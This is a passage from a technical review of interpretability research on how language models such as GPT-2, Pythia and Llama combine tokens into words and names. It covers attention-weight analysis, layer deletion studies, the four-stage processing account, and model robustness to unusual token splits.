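A simpler readout leaves less room for such recall. Morand and colleagues used 50 examples to fit a linear map from landmarks' vectors to their countries' vectors, then decoded the map's output into a name. With Phi-2's last-token states, the decoded country was exactly right for 74% of the facts that the model already knew. Averaging the states of all the name's tokens had helped the model spell names, but it lowered accuracy on this test. The last token's state thus seems to be a better source of facts about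 an entity than the average.

### Known and unknown names

A model can combine the tokens of an invented name as easily as those of a famous one, so recognizing a name takes more than combining its tokens. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of recognition in sparse autoencoder features at the last token of names of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They mainly studied Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B.

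They counted a name as known if the model gave at least two correct facts about it, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Each feature received a separation score, the difference between how often it was active on known names and on unknown ones:

$$s^{\text{known}} = f^{\text{known}} - f^{\text{unknown}}$$

Ranking each feature by its lowest score across the four types favors features that work for every type of name. One of the best features is active on "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The altered titles consist of ordinary words, so the features must depend on the whole combination. In Gemma 2 2B, the scores peaked around layer 9, in the middle of the network.

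These features affect what the model does. When Ferrando and colleagues put 100 questions about unknown entities to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and added the "unknown" feature's direction to its hidden states, the model refused to answer almost every time. Adding the "known" direction made it invent facts about a player who does not exist. Random features served as a control, but the added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden states, so the experiment doesn't show how much the model normally relies on these features. The effects were also weaker in the two larger models. The "unknown" direction works partly by reducing later heads' attention to the name, which keeps them from retrieving facts.

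In Pythia, the MLP in layer 1 already produced larger outputs for known athletes. It had little influence on which sport the model predicted, but Google DeepMind's team found that it seems to help later heads detect that the name belongs to an athlete. A model may therefore begin to recognize a name before retrieving any particular fact about it.

### One mechanism or one location?

In both words and names, attention heads in the first layers carry information from earlier tokens to the last one. Using probes, Feucht and colleagues found the same token erasure at the last token of both. *ToMMeR* (2025), a method for finding names in text, is based on the hypothesis that models bind a name's tokens together and so mark its boundaries in their hidden states.

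The next step may differ between words and names. For two-token words in Llama-2-7b, Busigin and Pinter traced much of the assembly to the MLP in layer 1. In Pythia 2.8B, the MLP in layer 1 was almost dispensable for finding an athlete's sport, and the lookup took five further MLPs. The timing in GPT-2 XL also suggests a difference. Two-token words reached Busigin and Pinter's 80% mark by layer 7, but the hidden states of names that helped most in causal tracing were at layer 15, and enrichment continued for many layers after that.

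These comparisons mix different measurements. Similarity to a single token can be high before every fact about the word is available, and a split word may go through its own enrichment later. Later layers also add facts to a one-token name such as "France", which needs no assembly. Enrichment is therefore better seen as a process that follows detokenization than as the form detokenization takes for names. The lookup in Pythia may still do both, since it has to recognize "Tim Duncan" as a unit to find his sport. A direct test would swap one half of a name and one half of a split word in the same model, with the same measure of success, but none of these studies did this.

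The token position also varies somewhat between names. For some athletes, the layer-16 head in Pythia attends to the second-to-last token of the name instead of the last. Google DeepMind's team conjectures, but did not test, that the model has already identified these athletes by that token, for example from four tokens of a five-token name, and has looked up their sport there. A word split into several tokens can also become predictable before its last token, but a name often contains a shorter name, and the model may retrieve facts about the shorter one first, as Vicuna's descriptions of Wales suggest.

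## What first-layer attention weights show without running the model

Probing and patching both need text to run the model on, so their results depend on which words the experimenters choose. Kamoda and colleagues avoided this by working mainly with the weights of GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model with 12 layers and 12 attention heads per layer. They calculated which earlier tokens the first-layer heads give the most weight to, then checked whether these are the tokens a model would need to combine to form a word.

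The method relies on a property that only the first layer has. In later layers, a hidden state depends on the whole text before it, so nobody can list its possible values. The first layer receives only the sum of two vectors from fixed tables:

$$x_i = e_i + p_i$$

Here $e_i$ is the embedding of the token at position $i$, and $p_i$ is the embedding of position $i$. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens and 1,024 positions, so its first layer can receive only about 51 million different vectors.

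### Splitting the attention score into six terms

The score that a head gives to position $j$ from the current position $i$ is the product of the query vector at $i$ and the key vector at $j$. Query and key are each a linear function of the input plus a constant vector, the bias. The key's bias adds the same amount to the score of every position $j$, and the softmax ignores anything added to all scores equally. The score therefore reduces to

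$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W x_j + b^\top x_j$$

where $W$ combines the head's query and key matrices, and $b$ comes from the query's bias.

GPT-2 also normalizes each vector before the head reads it. Most of this step is linear, so Kamoda and colleagues could absorb it into $W$ and $b$. The remaining part divides each vector by $\sigma_i$, the standard deviation of its entries. Replacing $x_i$ with $(e_i + p_i)/\sigma_i$ and multiplying out gives six terms:

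$$s_{ij} = \frac{e_i^\top W e_j + p_i^\top W p_j + p_i^\top W e_j + e_i^\top W p_j}{\sigma_i \sigma_j} + \frac{b^\top e_j + b^\top p_j}{\sigma_j}$$

The first four terms compare the current position with position $j$. The last two depend only on position $j$, so they favor certain tokens or positions regardless of the current token. The split is exact, but each term still depends somewhat on both token and position because $\sigma$ depends on the two together.

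A small example with invented numbers shows how the terms combine. Take the text "the sapiens", with the tokens _the, _sap and iens at positions 1, 2 and 3. Their embeddings are $(-1, 0)$, $(2, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$, the position embeddings are $(0, 1)$, $(0, 2)$ and $(0, 3)$, and every $\sigma$ is 1. The head has

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

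These are the scores at "iens" for each token it can attend to, including itself:

| Term | Depends on | _the | _sap | iens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $e_i^\top W e_j$ | both tokens | −3.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| $p_i^\top W p_j$ | both positions | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| $p_i^\top W e_j$ | current position, other token | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| $e_i^\top W p_j$ | current token, other position | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
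| $b^\top e_j$ | other token | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| $b^\top p_j$ | other position | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Total | | −1.7 | 11.8 | 10.1 |

The model divides the scores by the square root of the key's length, here $\sqrt{2}$, before the softmax. "_sap" then gets 77% of the attention, "iens" itself 23% and "_the" almost none. If "_sap" and "_the" trade places, the score of "_sap" drops to 9.7, below that of "iens". The token–token term for "_sap" is still 6.0, but "_sap" is no longer next to "iens".

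### Which tokens the heads pair up

The token–token term matters most for detokenization. Kamoda and colleagues took words and names that GPT-2 splits into two tokens, fixed the second token, and used this term to rank every token in the vocabulary as a possible first token. For "iens", the top token in head 7 (heads are numbered 0 to 11) is "_sap", which makes "sapiens", and the second is "Al", which makes "Aliens". For "tarian", the top token in head 4 is "Liber".

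The pairs also include names and phrases made of whole words. In head 7, "_Einstein" is paired with "_Albert", "_Korea" with "_North" and "_South", and "_chloride" with "_aluminum", "_copper" and "_sodium". Kamoda and colleagues published these pairs as examples that support detokenization, so the pairs don't show how often the top-ranked token is a poor match.

To measure the pattern across the whole vocabulary, they compared the token–token scores with how often each pair of tokens occurs side by side in OpenWebText, a public corpus of web pages. For each second token they calculated an AUROC, which is high if the first tokens of frequent pairs get high scores and about 0.5 if the scores are unrelated to frequency. The average AUROC over all second tokens was 0.88 for head 7, 0.81 for head 11 and 0.79 for head 6. Four of the twelve heads had averages below 0.5.

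Head 1 is one of those four, with 0.40. Its token–token term is largest when the two tokens are identical, so it mainly links a token to itself or to earlier copies, which doesn't help join "_sap" and "iens".

The AUROC is an imperfect measure of detokenization. Many frequent pairs, like "of the", aren't part of a word or name. Common tokens also precede almost everything, so a head could score well by favoring common tokens regardless of what follows. Kamoda and colleagues report no baseline that rules this out. The individual examples are harder to explain this way, since a general preference for common tokens would not put "_sap" first for "iens". The measure may also underrate some heads that do join words, since head 4, which produced the "Libertarian" example, has an AUROC of only 0.69.

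The term $b^\top e_j$ may help exclude pairs like "of the". In head 7 it has a correlation of −0.68 with token frequency, which means the head tends to favor rare tokens. Word fragments are usually rarer than "of", so the full score might separate fragments from such pairs better than the token–token term alone.

### The preference for nearby tokens

GPT-2 has no built-in preference for nearby tokens, but its first layer learned one through two of the position terms. The bias term $b^\top p_j$ rises steadily with position $j$. It doesn't depend on the current position, but it still favors nearby tokens because a position can attend only to itself and earlier ones. At position 200, for example, the highest available values are at 200 and the positions just before it.

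The term that compares the two positions is wave-shaped and is also high near the current position. After the softmax, the sum of the two terms puts nearly all the attention on nearby tokens, and the waves almost disappear.

Kamoda and colleagues checked this prediction by running GPT-2 on real text and averaging the attention weights at position 500. Head 7 behaved much as its position terms predicted. In head 1, the token at that position instead attended mainly to itself, because the head's token–token term, which ranges from −47 to 127, overwhelms the position terms. The position terms alone can therefore mislead, but the weights still explain head 1's behavior when all the relevant terms are included.

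Leaving out the token–token term, either of the two position terms or the token bias had a sizeable effect on the attention weights. Leaving out either of the two terms that mix tokens with positions had much less effect.

### Models with other position schemes

Kamoda and colleagues tested only GPT-2, which they acknowledge as a limitation. ALiBi uses a distance penalty that is fixed before training, so models with it favor nearby tokens from the start. Kamoda and colleagues suggest that this preference may also be obvious with rotary encoding. That is less clear, because only the rotation is fixed, and each head's trained weights determine how much the rotation affects the attention scores.

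Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, measured this difference between heads. In a rotary model, the score at distance $\Delta$ splits into a content part and a part that the rotation adds:

$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j + x_i^\top W_Q^\top \big(R(\Delta) - I\big) W_K\, x_j$$

Here $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the query and key matrices and $R(\Delta)$ is the rotation. Bento's measure, $\rho$, compares the size of the second part's matrix with the size of the first's, averaged over distances of 1, 2, 4 and so on. If $\rho$ is zero, none of these distances can affect the head's scores on any text.

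The measure $\rho$ varies systematically between heads. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, induction heads had low values, and $\rho$ correlated negatively with how strongly a head performs induction (−0.55 to −0.74). Bento did not look at heads that join words. Of these, heads that attend to the previous token should have high values, because they must distinguish that token from the same token further back.

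The first layer of a rotary model receives only token embeddings, so one can calculate its score for a pair of tokens at a given distance. But that score no longer splits into separate token and position terms, because the effect of distance depends on the tokens. Many newer models, including Llama 3 and Gemma 2, also have no bias in their linear layers, so the two terms with $b$ disappear.

Position is harder to isolate in later layers. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) takes GPT-2's position vectors directly from its weights, but estimating them for the rotary Pythia models required running the models on random tokens and averaging the hidden states at each position.

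### What a head writes

The attention score determines where a head looks. What it adds to the residual stream depends on a different matrix, $W_{VO}$, which combines its value and output weights. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, used it to infer what heads do in six models, from GPT-2 XL to Llama-3.1 70B. For each head they calculated

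$$M = E\, W_{VO}\, U$$

where $E$ is the embedding table and $U$ the unembedding matrix. Each entry of $M$ gives the strength with which the head promotes one token when it attends to another.

One study tested whether a head maps countries to capitals by taking pairs such as France and Paris and counting how often the capital is among the tokens the head promotes most for the country, usually the top 10 or 25. A head counted as performing the operation if this was true for at least 15% of the pairs. The study tested 20 operations this way, including one that turns a word into a compound, such as "hot" into "hotdog".

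Running the models supported most of these inferences. In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation between the score from the weights and the head's output was above 0.7 for most operations. Removing up to 150 heads identified for capitals cut Pythia 12B's accuracy on capitals from 97% to 0% and barely changed its accuracy on other tasks. Removing random heads instead left accuracy on capitals at 95%.

$M$ contains only single tokens, so Elhelo and Geva checked whether its scores also predict how heads respond to words and names of several tokens. For 53 of 64 combinations of model and operation, the correlation was about the same as for single tokens or higher, and in the rest it was at least 0.63. Heads thus respond to the last token of a split name much as they respond to a name with its own token, as one would expect if earlier layers had assembled the name.

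Elhelo and Geva also had GPT-4o describe what each head does, based on the tokens it affects most. Some heads complete word fragments, turning "inhib" into "inhibition" and "resil" into "resilience". These heads could supply a whole word from its first piece, but $M$ doesn't show whether they attend to that piece when the rest of the word follows.

The method works less well in the early layers, which matter most for detokenization. GPT-4o found a pattern in 60% to 96% of heads in the middle and upper layers of GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, but only in 20% to 60% of those in the early and last layers. Elhelo and Geva suggest that early layers may not yet work in terms of output tokens. Their method therefore doesn't show what the first-layer heads write after attending to "_sap", which Kamoda and colleagues also leave out.

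### Heads that merge pieces of a word

*Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (2019) reported a head in a translation model that joins pieces of words, before anyone had looked for such heads in large language models. In *Information Flow Routes* (2024), Ferrando and Voita found them in Llama-2-7b by running it on 1,000 sentences.

They used each head's contribution to the residual stream instead of its attention weights, because a large weight on a small vector has little effect. If a vector $z$ is one of several that add up to $y$, its contribution is

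$$\max\big(\lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert z - y \rVert_1,\; 0\big)$$

rescaled so that all contributions sum to one. Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries, so a vector close to the total counts for a lot and one that points elsewhere counts for nothing.

They define a subword merging head as one that meets two conditions, each in at least 70% of cases. On later pieces of a word, more than half of its influence comes from earlier pieces of the same word. On the first piece, its influence is at most 0.005%. They excluded heads that only attend to the previous token. The heads that qualified were in the lower layers and among the most important there.

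The second condition concerns when a model should prefer nearby tokens. This preference should apply only when there are tokens to join, so a model must have some way to switch it off for a word with its own token. Kamoda and colleagues could not explain this switch and left finding the weights behind it to future work. The heads that Ferrando and Voita describe do switch off, but running the model on text doesn't show which weights cause this.

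A head with no tokens to join might attend to the first token of the text, since its attention weights must add up to one. In GPT-2, the first position embedding has an unusually large variance, so its $\sigma$ is large. The first token's scores are negative before normalization, and dividing them by this $\sigma$ brings them close to zero, which makes them high compared with the others. Kamoda and colleagues also cite a measurement on GPT-2 medium in which the value vector of the start-of-text token was 19.4 times smaller than average, so a head attending there would add little. But in longer texts, nearby tokens score higher than the first token. At position 500, the position terms of head 7 give the first token almost no attention, so attending to the first token cannot be the whole explanation.

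In longer words, too, attention does not always favor the nearest token. Lad and colleagues (2024) gave Pythia 2.8B sequences of 16 tokens, some of which ended in a four-token word (*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*). In head 5 of layer 2, the last token of such a word attended most to the word's first token, the furthest away. This pattern did not appear in sequences without a word at the end.

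Reading the weights can cover all 2.5 billion pairs of GPT-2 tokens, including pairs no experimenter would think to test. But a high score for "_sap" shows only that a head would attend to it, and the analysis leaves out the MLP that combines the pieces. Kamoda and colleagues suggest that the first layer may capture the main mechanism because GPT-2 small has only 12 layers. However, *Inside the LLM Word Factory* found through patching experiments that models with learned position embeddings, such as GPT-2, take five to ten layers to assemble a word. In Llama-2-7b, patching the first layer had no effect, so an analysis of its first-layer weights would have missed the second-layer heads that carry most of the signal.

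## Deleting and swapping layers and the four-stage account

Weight analysis and patching show how a model combines particular tokens. A much coarser experiment removes a whole layer and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. Lad, Lee, Gurnee and Tegmark did this in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024, revised 2025) and concluded that models process text in four stages, beginning with detokenization.

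### Removing one layer or exchanging two

They tested 16 models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters: four each from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, three each from Microsoft's Phi and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and two from Llama 3.2. To delete a layer, they set its output to zero, so the residual stream reached the next layer unchanged. They also swapped neighbouring layers. They did both at every depth, each time on a million tokens from the Pile, without retraining.

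Let $x$ be the stream before two neighbouring layers, and let $A$ and $B$ be what these layers add to it. The three versions of the model then produce

$$\text{intact: } x + A(x) + B\big(x + A(x)\big)$$

$$A \text{ deleted: } x + B(x)$$

$$\text{swapped: } x + B(x) + A\big(x + B(x)\big)$$

If $B$ depends on what $A$ has just written, both interventions do harm, but if both layers mostly read what was already in $x$, the swap changes little.

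The models kept 72% to 95% of their original top-1 accuracy, which counts only the most likely next token. That range presumably excludes the first and last layers, since changing either one made scores on three standard benchmarks collapse. Changing the middle layers did little harm.

Lad and colleagues attribute this robustness partly to the residual stream, which lets training build several paths to the same output, so losing one of them may not matter much.

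No such alternatives exist at the first layer, and all later layers learned to work with residual streams that contain its output. In Pythia, the first MLP depends only on the current token, so it works like an extension of the embedding table. Deleting it changes the starting vector of every token, including tokens that are whole words. The collapse caused by deleting the first layer is therefore weak evidence for detokenization.

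*First Attentions Last* (2025) removed only the attention block from one layer at a time, in models of up to 34 billion parameters. Removing the first block did the most damage in every model. In Llama-2-7b, it did up to 7.9 times as much damage as removing a later one. But the heads that carry the first piece of a split word in that model are in the second layer, so the most damaging block to remove is not the one that joins the pieces.

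### The four stages

| Stage | Proposed function | Approximate place |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine nearby tokens into representations of words and phrases | First layers |
| Feature engineering | Build up information about the entity or task | Up to about the midpoint |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn this information into candidate next tokens | Second half |
| Residual sharpening | Suppress unlikely candidates and settle the probabilities | Last few layers |

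Lad and colleagues support each stage with separate measurements. For feature engineering, they trained probes on the Word-in-Context dataset to predict whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked around the middle and then fell. The peak was small, since accuracy never got much above 60% and guessing gives 50%.

They also compared layers' outputs before and after a swap in Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL. In the layers they assign to feature engineering, an MLP moved to its neighbour's position produced output closer to the neighbour's usual output than to its own. They read this as a sign that neighbouring layers jointly refine the same features. They place the boundary between the second and third stages about halfway through the network, where this pattern changed sharply and the MLPs became more specialized.

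The evidence for prediction ensembling comes from individual neurons. The researchers sorted these by the output tokens they promote or suppress, much as Voita and colleagues did for OPT. Prediction neurons strongly promote a small set of tokens, while suppression neurons strongly lower the scores of a small set. The share of prediction neurons peaks at roughly 85% of a model's depth, and the logit lens readout approaches the final prediction fastest while that share is rising.

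In GPT-2 XL, Lad and colleagues trained probes on such neurons to predict whether the final token of a text ends in "ing". Probes on the best single neurons did about as well as the model, and probes on groups of neurons sometimes did better. This is consistent with the model combining contributions from many neurons to make a prediction, but a trained probe may weight those contributions differently than the model does.

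In the last layers, prediction neurons become rarer, suppression neurons become much more common, and MLP outputs reach their largest size. To test whether late layers sharpen the prediction, Lad and colleagues ran each layer twice in blocks of five, in the order 5, 5, 6, 6 and so on. Doubling layers in the second half made the models' predictions more confident, and at 80% to 90% of depth it also improved some benchmark scores. The version published at NeurIPS, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, calls this last stage "residual calibration" and describes the whole account as a hypothesis, whereas the earlier version called it a framework.

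### Attention to nearby tokens

For detokenization, the main measurement across the network is the share of each layer's attention that goes to the five preceding tokens. This share falls gradually with depth, as expected if models join nearby tokens first. A more specific example from the same work is the head in Pythia 2.8B that links the end of a four-token word to its beginning.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, point out that a falling share of attention to nearby tokens may only mean that later layers attend to more tokens, or to tokens further away. The decline is also gradual, so it doesn't mark where the first stage ends.

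Attention sinks could produce the same decline. These are tokens, usually the first in the text, that receive much of a head's attention although the head takes little information from them. Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to nearby tokens. If a sink then receives 80% of the total and the remaining 20% is divided in the same proportions as before, the nearby tokens' share drops to 12%, though the head may still prefer them to other non-sink tokens as much as it did before.

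*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) divides processing into three phases, separated by the appearance and disappearance of massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries of a hidden state. In the first phase, attention mixes information broadly across tokens. Mixing drops sharply once the massive activations appear, which happens after one layer in some models and after about 20% of the layers in others. In the last phase, attention becomes local. The paper agrees with the four-stage account that the early layers gather information from other tokens, but in the four-stage account attention is mainly local in the early layers, not the late ones.

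Kaplan and colleagues' comparison with single-token words separates the pieces of a word from ordinary neighbours, which neither measurement does. In Llama-2-7b it showed a large excess of attention to a word's own pieces in the second and third layers, which reversed in the fourth. This boundary is much sharper than the decline over five tokens suggests.

### Cutting off the earlier tokens

Deleting a layer affects every position at once. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, left the current token's own processing alone and changed only what it could read from earlier tokens. They used Llama-2-7b, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B, which all have 32 layers, and Llemma-7B for arithmetic. From a chosen layer $k$ onwards, they tried several manipulations:

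- **Noise:** they replaced the earlier tokens' hidden states after layer $k$ with random vectors of the same length, or shuffled the entries of each state. Later layers then continued as normal.
- **Freezing:** all later layers read the earlier tokens' states as they stood after layer $k$.
- **No attention:** they skipped the attention part of every layer after $k$.

Noise tests whether the model still needs to read the earlier tokens, and freezing tests whether those tokens need any further processing. On 194 questions about capital cities, freezing did no harm from about the middle of the network on, while noise stopped doing harm only in roughly the last 30% of layers. Models therefore went on reading the earlier tokens for several layers after those tokens needed no further processing.

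In most cases performance stayed near chance up to a critical layer and then improved steeply. For Llama-2-7b with frozen states, that layer was 8, which is later than the layers where the same model assembles a split word (about 2 to 6, depending on the number of pieces). This makes sense if the model also has to add facts to its representation of the country's name before the last token can use it, as in the experiments on factual recall. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz propose two phases, and the first, in which a model gathers information from earlier tokens, therefore includes much more than detokenization.

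They also replaced the state of "Italy" with that of "France" from another prompt. The model answered "Paris" when the swap was made before a transition point, but it still answered "Rome" when the swap was made in roughly the last third of the network, because the information needed for the answer had already reached the last position.

The pattern was weaker on other tasks. On a reading-comprehension test, Mistral-7B matched its normal score only when the researchers froze the states after layer 30. In sums of single-digit numbers, noise was harmless only in the last 10% of layers, and skipping attention reduced performance to chance, whichever layer the skipping began at. Every number in a sum affects the answer, which may be why the model keeps attending to them.

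### Deeper and newer models

Csordás and colleagues extended the skipping experiments to Llama 3.1 models of up to 405 billion parameters and to Qwen 3, mostly on ten school-level maths problems. Instead of measuring only the final prediction, they measured how much skipping one layer changes what each later layer writes. If $\Delta_l$ is the vector that layer $l$ normally adds and $\bar\Delta_l$ is what it adds after an earlier layer has been skipped, the change is

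$$\frac{\lVert \Delta_l - \bar\Delta_l \rVert_2}{\lVert \Delta_l \rVert_2}$$

In one version, they skipped the layer only at positions up to a chosen token and measured the change only at later positions. This isolates the information a layer passes to later tokens, and the first piece of a word can influence the last only through such information. In the Llama models, skipping a layer in the first half had a large effect on later tokens, while skipping one in the second half had almost none. The late layers still mattered for the prediction made at the current token.

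This result supports a boundary near the middle, where Lad and colleagues saw the swapped layers change their behaviour, but it does not show a separate one where detokenization ends. A second measurement gives slight evidence of one. Csordás and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between each layer's output and the stream it is added to. Zero means the layer adds something new, a positive value means it strengthens what is there, and a negative value means it removes some of it.

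In Llama 3.1 70B, the value was near zero in the first layer, then mostly positive, then mostly negative until the middle of the network. The researchers take the start as a sign that the model is collecting context from neighbouring tokens. The negative values are consistent with token erasure, but the measure averages over positions and doesn't identify what the layers remove.

Qwen 3 32B behaved differently. Its early layers hardly used what earlier layers had computed at previous tokens. Information began to combine across positions only around layer 40 of 64, and a single layer moved most of it. But the test used school maths problems, which consist largely of digits and common words, so this is weak evidence against detokenization in the first layers.

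To see whether deeper models do new kinds of processing, Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of the 14B version. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the larger model seems to spread similar work over more layers. This need not apply to the first stage. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* reports that Pythia 1B, with 16 layers, and Pythia 6.9B, with 32, assembled a two-token word by the same layer, so for those models it would be misleading to give the end of the first stage as a percentage of depth.

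Middle layers also matter more than the 2024 results suggested. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) studied Falcon-H1, which combines attention with state-space components that carry a running summary of the text. Removing attention from the first third of the layers lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 56.8% to 27.8%, while removing it from the last third lowered the score only to 55.3%. On maths problems, removing attention from the middle third reduced the score to zero. These results do not conflict with those of Lad and colleagues, who changed only one or two layers and mostly measured next-token prediction.

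*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that models combine information mainly in the middle layers, while the outer layers mostly preserve and route features of the input. It studied abstract rules rather than words. Models may combine tokens into a word at a different depth from where they combine facts into a conclusion, so a stage defined only as "composition" would be ambiguous.

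### Averages and compensation

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, found that models need more layers to predict some tokens than others. They used the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens that first applies a trained linear map to the hidden state. In four models, including Llama-3-8b, function words such as "the" and punctuation became the top-ranked prediction in earlier layers than nouns and verbs. When an answer had several tokens, such as "New York City", the first token needed more layers than the rest.

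At a given layer, a model may be refining its prediction at one position while still gathering context at another. If each token switched abruptly from one stage to the next, but at different layers spread evenly between 4 and 12, the average across tokens would change gradually, with no clear boundary. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that their stages reflect such averages and that several stages can occur in one layer.

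Gupta and colleagues also found predictions in the earliest layers. After Pythia 6.9B's first layer, more than 75% of the top-ranked next tokens were among the ten most common in the vocabulary, compared with 33% after the last layer. About 80% of those early guesses later changed. The tuned lens has a constant term that can itself favor common tokens, so these guesses may reflect the lens more than the model. The researchers report further tests of the lens to address this. Whatever their source, the guesses appear before the third stage, in some of the same layers that assemble words.

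Compensation between layers can make deletion understate a layer's contribution. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that neighbouring layers systematically counteract each other's contributions in most of the open models it examined. Suppose one layer adds a vector $v$ and the next responds by adding $-0.6v$. Deleting the first layer also removes the response, so the stream changes by only $0.4v$. This small effect would suggest that the first layer does little, although it wrote a large vector.

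A more specific test of the first stage would compare the effects of deleting the same early layers on two sets of text, one made only of single-token words and the other full of split words. If those layers mainly join fragments, deleting them should harm predictions more on the second set. The averages over a million tokens from the Pile do not separate the two kinds of text.

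## How well models cope with unusual token splits and misspellings

If early layers can assemble a word from its pieces, a model should understand at least some words whose pieces it has never seen together. Researchers test this by changing the input and scoring the model's answers. These tests can cover many tasks and languages, and they work on commercial models whose weights are secret.

The tests change the input in three different ways:

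| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Same letters, non-canonical split | The single token _cat becomes _, c and at |
| Different letters | "explains" becomes "expkains" |
| Canonical split that misleads | The Chinese words for "grapes" and "teeth", side by side, become the token for "Portugal" |

Only a non-canonical split isolates the effect of tokenization. A typo usually changes both the letters and the tokens.

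### Random splits and single characters

Experiments on Llama-2-7b indicate that the model assembles words in the layers after the embedding table. Early evidence that models would cope badly with non-canonical splits came from the embedding table itself, which is only the model's input. In *Tokenization Falling Short*, Chai, Fang and colleagues (2024) added the embeddings of "assign" and "ment" and found a cosine similarity of only 0.21 to the embedding of "assignment". They concluded that models do not capture how words are composed.

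*Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested behaviour more broadly, using 20 benchmarks and three instruction-tuned models (models further trained to respond to requests). Each model received the prompts in their canonical tokenization, in a random finer split and as single characters.

To make a random split, a program cuts each canonical token into smaller tokens from the same vocabulary. Choosing every piece with equal chances would favour some splits over others, so the program first counts the possibilities. If $W(i)$ is the number of ways to split what remains of the token after its first $i$ characters, the program chooses a piece that ends at character $j$ with probability

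$$P(i \to j) = \frac{W(j)}{W(i)}, \qquad W(i) = \sum_j W(j)$$

where the sum covers every piece in the vocabulary that could come next. Suppose the vocabulary contains "c", "a", "t", "ca", "at" and "cat". The word "cat" then has four splits, two of which begin with "c". The program picks "c" with probability 1/2, and "ca" or "cat" with probability 1/4 each. After "c" it picks "a" or "at" with probability 1/2, so each of the four splits has probability 1/4. In the published pseudocode the whole token counts as one of its own splits, so some tokens stay intact.

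This is the share of its canonical score that each model kept, averaged over the 20 benchmarks:

| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Models that scored higher with canonical tokenization also kept more of their score when text was split in other ways. Zheng and colleagues used BPE-dropout to vary how finely text was split. This method skips each merge of byte-pair encoding with a chosen probability. Scores generally fell as the token sequence grew longer relative to the canonical one.

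The percentages in the table somewhat overstate how well the models cope, because eleven of the benchmarks are multiple choice and a model that only guesses still keeps part of its score. On COPA, which has two options per question, OLMo-2 fell from 93.8% to 60.2% when its input was split into single characters. It kept 64% of its score, but only about 10 of the 44 points it had above the 50% expected from guessing. Even with canonical input, Qwen-2.5 scored 46.0% on Winogrande, which also has two options, so its small loss there is uninformative.

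The nine benchmarks with free-form answers mostly avoid this problem, and the models kept slightly more of their scores on them. Zheng and colleagues suggest that longer answers help because a model generates canonical tokens, which then become part of its input.

Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, studied how this tolerance develops during training. They ran checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B on coding prompts, each split into tokens in the canonical way and in other ways, and compared the hidden states at the prompt's last token. The average difference between the canonical and other splits shrank over pretraining in every layer they plotted except the last, but did not disappear. Results were similar for prompts with typos. The difference grew in the last layer, but the hidden state there differs from the one before it only by a normalization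 step, so the growth may reflect a change of scale.

### Splits that work better than the canonical one

For some tasks the canonical split is a handicap. Zheng and colleagues built four tasks that should depend on spelling or digits and gave them to Llama-3.1-8B:

| Task | Canonical split | Alternative split |
|---|---|---|
| Count a letter in a string | 66.5% | 73.5% |
| Write words whose initials form an acronym | 49.7% | 57.4% |
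| Choose the right description of a piece of code | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| Add or subtract ten-digit numbers | 36.5% | 70.2% |

For arithmetic, the alternative tokenization changes only how the digits are grouped. Llama-3.1's tokenizer groups them in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0. Grouping from the right gives 1, 000 and 000, so the last group always holds the hundreds, tens and ones, and the group before it holds the thousands. This raised the model's score by 33.7 percentage points, nearly doubling it.

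On the other three tasks, giving the model single characters raised its score by between 7 and 14 points. But on CUTE, an existing benchmark that tests operations on characters, words and sentences, the same model lost 15.3 points with single characters.

To get varied answers, Jain and colleagues ran OLMo-2-7B on several token splits of the same prompt, had it choose the most likely token at every step, and counted a problem as solved if any of the answers was right. On a test of short programming problems, the method solved some that repeated random sampling from the prompt's canonical split did not, but it could hurt performance on easy problems.

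### Why base models produce nonsense

The models in these benchmarks were all instruction-tuned. Base models, which have only learned to continue text, behave very differently. Zheng and colleagues gave the base versions of OLMo-2 and Llama-3.1 requests split into single characters and measured the fraction of output words that appeared in a list of 10,000 common English words. The better model's fraction was only 0.317. When asked for a recipe, one base model began "I aam glade tio hear", which is garbled but still a reply to the request.

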